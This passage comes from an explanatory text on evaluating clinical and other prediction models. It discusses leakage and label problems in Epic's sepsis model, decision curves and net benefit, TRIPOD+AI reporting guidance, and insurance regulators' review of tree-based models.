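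Karandeep Singh, who worked on the validation, blames the model's poor performance on its labels. He explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use differently, and dated its onset to when a doctor intervened. The model therefore learned to predict the cases that doctors recognise, at the time they recognise them. Singh adds that Epic's analysis used a different definition of sepsis but wasn't wrong. Epic replied that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses because it would reduce false alarms. But a higher threshold would also have missed more cases, and the AUC would still have been 0.63.

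In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) looked for leakage directly. The model's features included antibiotics, which doctors often order because they already suspect an infection. Using 77,582 stays at the same hospital, the team calculated the model's performance three times, each time leaving out more of the later scores.

| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis cases found | Precision |
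|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign that doctors suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of suspicion were orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, at least one such order came before the patient met the criteria. Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of stays, so random alerts would also have had a precision of about 5%. Someone who saw only a ROC curve of all the scores would have thought the model was very good. Leakage may not explain the whole drop, because an earlier cut-off also gives the model less information about each patient, as Kamran and colleagues acknowledge.

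The first version also performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, using scores it produced in live use (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). The second version did better than the first at every site. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version, and was close to the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported.

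| Health system | AUC | Threshold that finds 60% of cases | Precision at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

A hospital can't simply copy another's threshold. A threshold of 37 finds 60% of sepsis cases at Emory but would find fewer at Michigan. MetroHealth has the highest AUC but lower precision than Oregon, because 1.8% of its visits involved sepsis, compared with 6.4% at Oregon.

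The AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90 when the team left out scores from after doctors first showed signs of suspecting sepsis, so the second version seems to depend much less on what doctors already know. False alarms remain a problem, because staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for every case that begins within the next 12 hours.

This validation also has problems with its labels. It counts a patient as having sepsis only if doctors ordered both cultures and antibiotics, so a correct alert for a patient whose sepsis nobody treats counts as false. Alerts can also influence the labels, because a doctor who responds to one by ordering cultures and antibiotics helps make it count as correct. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in recorded sepsis rates after the switch to the second version, and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the first. A large effect therefore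 seems unlikely, although alerts could have changed when doctors placed their orders without changing the number of cases.

The study was not designed to measure whether the model saves lives. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first.

### Net benefit and decision curves

Whether a model with 20% precision is worth using depends on how much harm a false alarm does. Net benefit takes this into account by subtracting false positives from true positives, with a weight that depends on the threshold t:

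net benefit = TP/N − FP/N × t/(1 − t).

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, and N is the number of cases. The weight t/(1 − t) expresses the harm of a false positive as a fraction of the benefit of a true positive. At a threshold of 0.5 the weight is 1, meaning that a wasted appointment does as much harm as reaching a dropout does good. The dropout classifier's net benefit is then

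(140 − 80) / 1,000 = 0.06.

This is as good as finding 60 dropouts among 1,000 students with no false alarms. The highest possible value is 0.2, the share of students who drop out.

A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, as *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) explains. The plot usually includes two simple alternatives, here contacting every student and contacting nobody. Contacting nobody always has a net benefit of zero.

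| Threshold | Weight of a false alarm | Using the classifier | Contacting everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.168 | 0.111 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.116 | −0.143 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.060 | −0.600 |
| 0.7 | 2.33 | 0.018 | −1.667 |

The classifier beats both alternatives at all four thresholds. Its advantage over contacting everyone is smallest at 0.1, where wasted appointments matter least. Some models do worse than such a simple rule at some thresholds. *Robust and Explainable Bicuspid Aortic Valve Diagnosis Using Stacked Ensembles on Echocardiography* (2026) reports a decision curve for a model that detects a heart-valve defect. Below a threshold of about 0.23, treating everyone as positive had a slightly higher net benefit than using the model.

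A model can also be useful despite imperfect calibration. When Van Calster and colleagues tested ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, their data contained 23% more malignant tumours than the model predicted. Its net benefit was still higher than that of giving advanced surgery to all patients or to none at every threshold from 5% to 40%. At the 10% threshold, using the model instead of giving all 894 patients advanced surgery would avoid 296 unnecessary operations but miss 20 malignant tumours. If each missed tumour counts as nine unnecessary operations, the net gain is equivalent to 296 − 180 = 116 avoided operations. However, miscalibration near the threshold can make a model worse than one of the simple alternatives.

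Net benefit is calculated from the same recorded outcomes as the other plots, so leakage can inflate it too. It also counts every flagged dropout as a success, whether or not the appointment helps. If the appointments prevented no dropouts, the net benefit at 0.5 would still be 0.06. To find out whether the appointments work, the university could offer them to a random half of the flagged students and compare the two halves' dropout rates.

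### What current guidance asks for

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that a study of a medical prediction model should report. It doesn't require any particular plot, but researchers should name all the measures and plots they used to evaluate the model and explain why they chose them. They should also report performance with confidence intervals, including for important subgroups, and "consider plots" to present it.

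Other items on the checklist help readers find faults that the plots miss. A study should define the outcome and state how and when the researchers assessed it, which can expose unreliable labels. It should give the same details for each feature, which can expose leakage. It should also identify any differences between the development data and the test data. But Collins and colleagues stress that the checklist is for reporting and doesn't measure a study's quality, so a study could meet all these requirements by honestly describing a poor evaluation.

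Van Calster and colleagues recommend the AUC and three plots: the score distributions, a calibration plot (preferably smoothed) and a decision curve for net benefit. The version published in a medical journal, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), gives the same list.

They also ask for confidence intervals where possible, except for measures of clinical usefulness, where the need for them is disputed. Early recommendations called for test data with at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller class, a standard the university's 200 dropouts would meet. Researchers should publish their plans in advance where they can, which makes it harder to report only flattering results. Even good discrimination and calibration, they argue, don't justify using a model in practice without evidence that it leads to better decisions.

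Neither document requires feature-effect curves. Collins, Moons, Van Calster and several others worked on both documents, so agreement between the two is not independent support for either.

Insurance regulators often review models that insurers have built to set prices. In the United States, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners' *Appendix B-Trees* (2022) lists information that a state regulator may need about random forests and similar models for car and home insurance. It ranks each item from level 1, necessary to begin a review, to level 4, usually requested only if there are serious concerns. To show how much data is missing, the insurer can use a table instead of a graph.

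Many of the level 1 items concern the data. Regulators should find out where the data came from, how the insurer checked data from outside sources, and how it handled missing values. The guidance also suggests asking whether there is a systematic reason for the missing values. Asking this could have exposed the problem with the untested patients in the diabetes-risk model. Another level 1 item is whether anyone used the validation data before training was complete. At level 2, an insurer whose model was built on national data should show that the model fits the state in question or the surrounding region.

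Not every model needs to meet every item. In a draft manual for its own reviewers, NAIC (2025) also says it does not assume regulatory authority or recommend whether a state should accept a model.

Xuan and colleagues point out that explanations can be manipulated to mislead. A plot supplied by an interested party is therefore not independent evidence. A buyer or regulator who can run the model on other cases can draw new plots and compare them with the supplier's. Wong and colleagues recommend that hospitals planning to use the second sepsis model test it on their own patients.
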